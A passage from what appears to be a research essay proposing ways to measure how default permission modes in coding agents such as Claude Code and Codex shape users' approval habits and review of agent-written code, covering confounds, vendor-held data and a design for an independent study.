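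The new default also didn't apply to many people. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in a terminal an option given at launch overrides a saved setting, which overrides the built-in default. The VS Code extension also remembers the last mode the user picked, if it was manual, automatic editing or auto. If 40% of Team users kept their old mode for such reasons, an average rise of four actions across all Team users would mean a rise of about 6.7 among the rest. The researcher could leave out people on both plans who had fixed a mode before August 7, but would need to keep those who went back to manual afterwards, since their return is part of the result. Some users with a saved preference also saw a one-time prompt inviting them to switch, so the estimate would combine the effects of the default and the prompt.

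Administrators on Team plans could override the change and keep manual mode, and those on Enterprise plans could turn on auto mode early. Either choice would make the plans look more alike and understate the default's effect.

A narrower version could avoid comparing different customers by following people who have both a personal Max account and an Enterprise account at work. The bank engineer had a manual default on both until August 14, then auto at home and manual at work, then auto on both. The first period would show how her habits differ between home and work under the same default, and the middle period would show how much the default adds to that difference.

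### Data that vendors hold

Anthropic could run this comparison, because it needs to know each account's subscription plan and permission mode to apply its defaults. It has published approval rates, plan rejections and the share of sessions starting in bypass mode for all users together, not by subscription plan.

Johnston and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that people gave OpenAI's Codex, but only for individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The same figure from OpenAI for organizational accounts would show whether their users give Codex smaller tasks. JetBrains could publish its figures for agent-written code by company size if it asked about both in the same survey.

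Vendors can link survey answers to usage records. Anthropic did this for about 9,700 people and found that women's share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, after accounting for occupation. Adding a question about employer size and age would allow the same analysis for startups and enterprises. It would still not show whether people read the code, and the respondents, who had at least five sessions in a few weeks, are not typical of all account holders.

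### What an independent study would need to record

An independent study could follow people who use an agent both at work and on a personal project. For each session it would need to record:

- the permission mode, any changes to it, and whether the user, an administrator or the tool's maker chose it
- the task, including the age of the code and the quality of its tests
- the stakes, as a description written before the session of who a fault would harm and how badly
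- the person's experience with programming, with agents and with the subject, as three separate measures
- whether the person read or tested the output before relying on it

For the last item, an editor can log which changed files a person opened and for how long. It can do this without copying any code, which might make companies more willing to take part. But opening a file doesn't prove that the person understood it. Researchers could add a few test tasks with planted faults, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, to see whether people who open files also catch more mistakes.

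A large company could test the effect of defaults more cleanly than the August rollout allows by randomly choosing which teams start in auto mode. The teams would share an employer and similar rules, so a difference between them would probably come from the default. Repeating the experiment at a group of startups would show whether the effect differs there.
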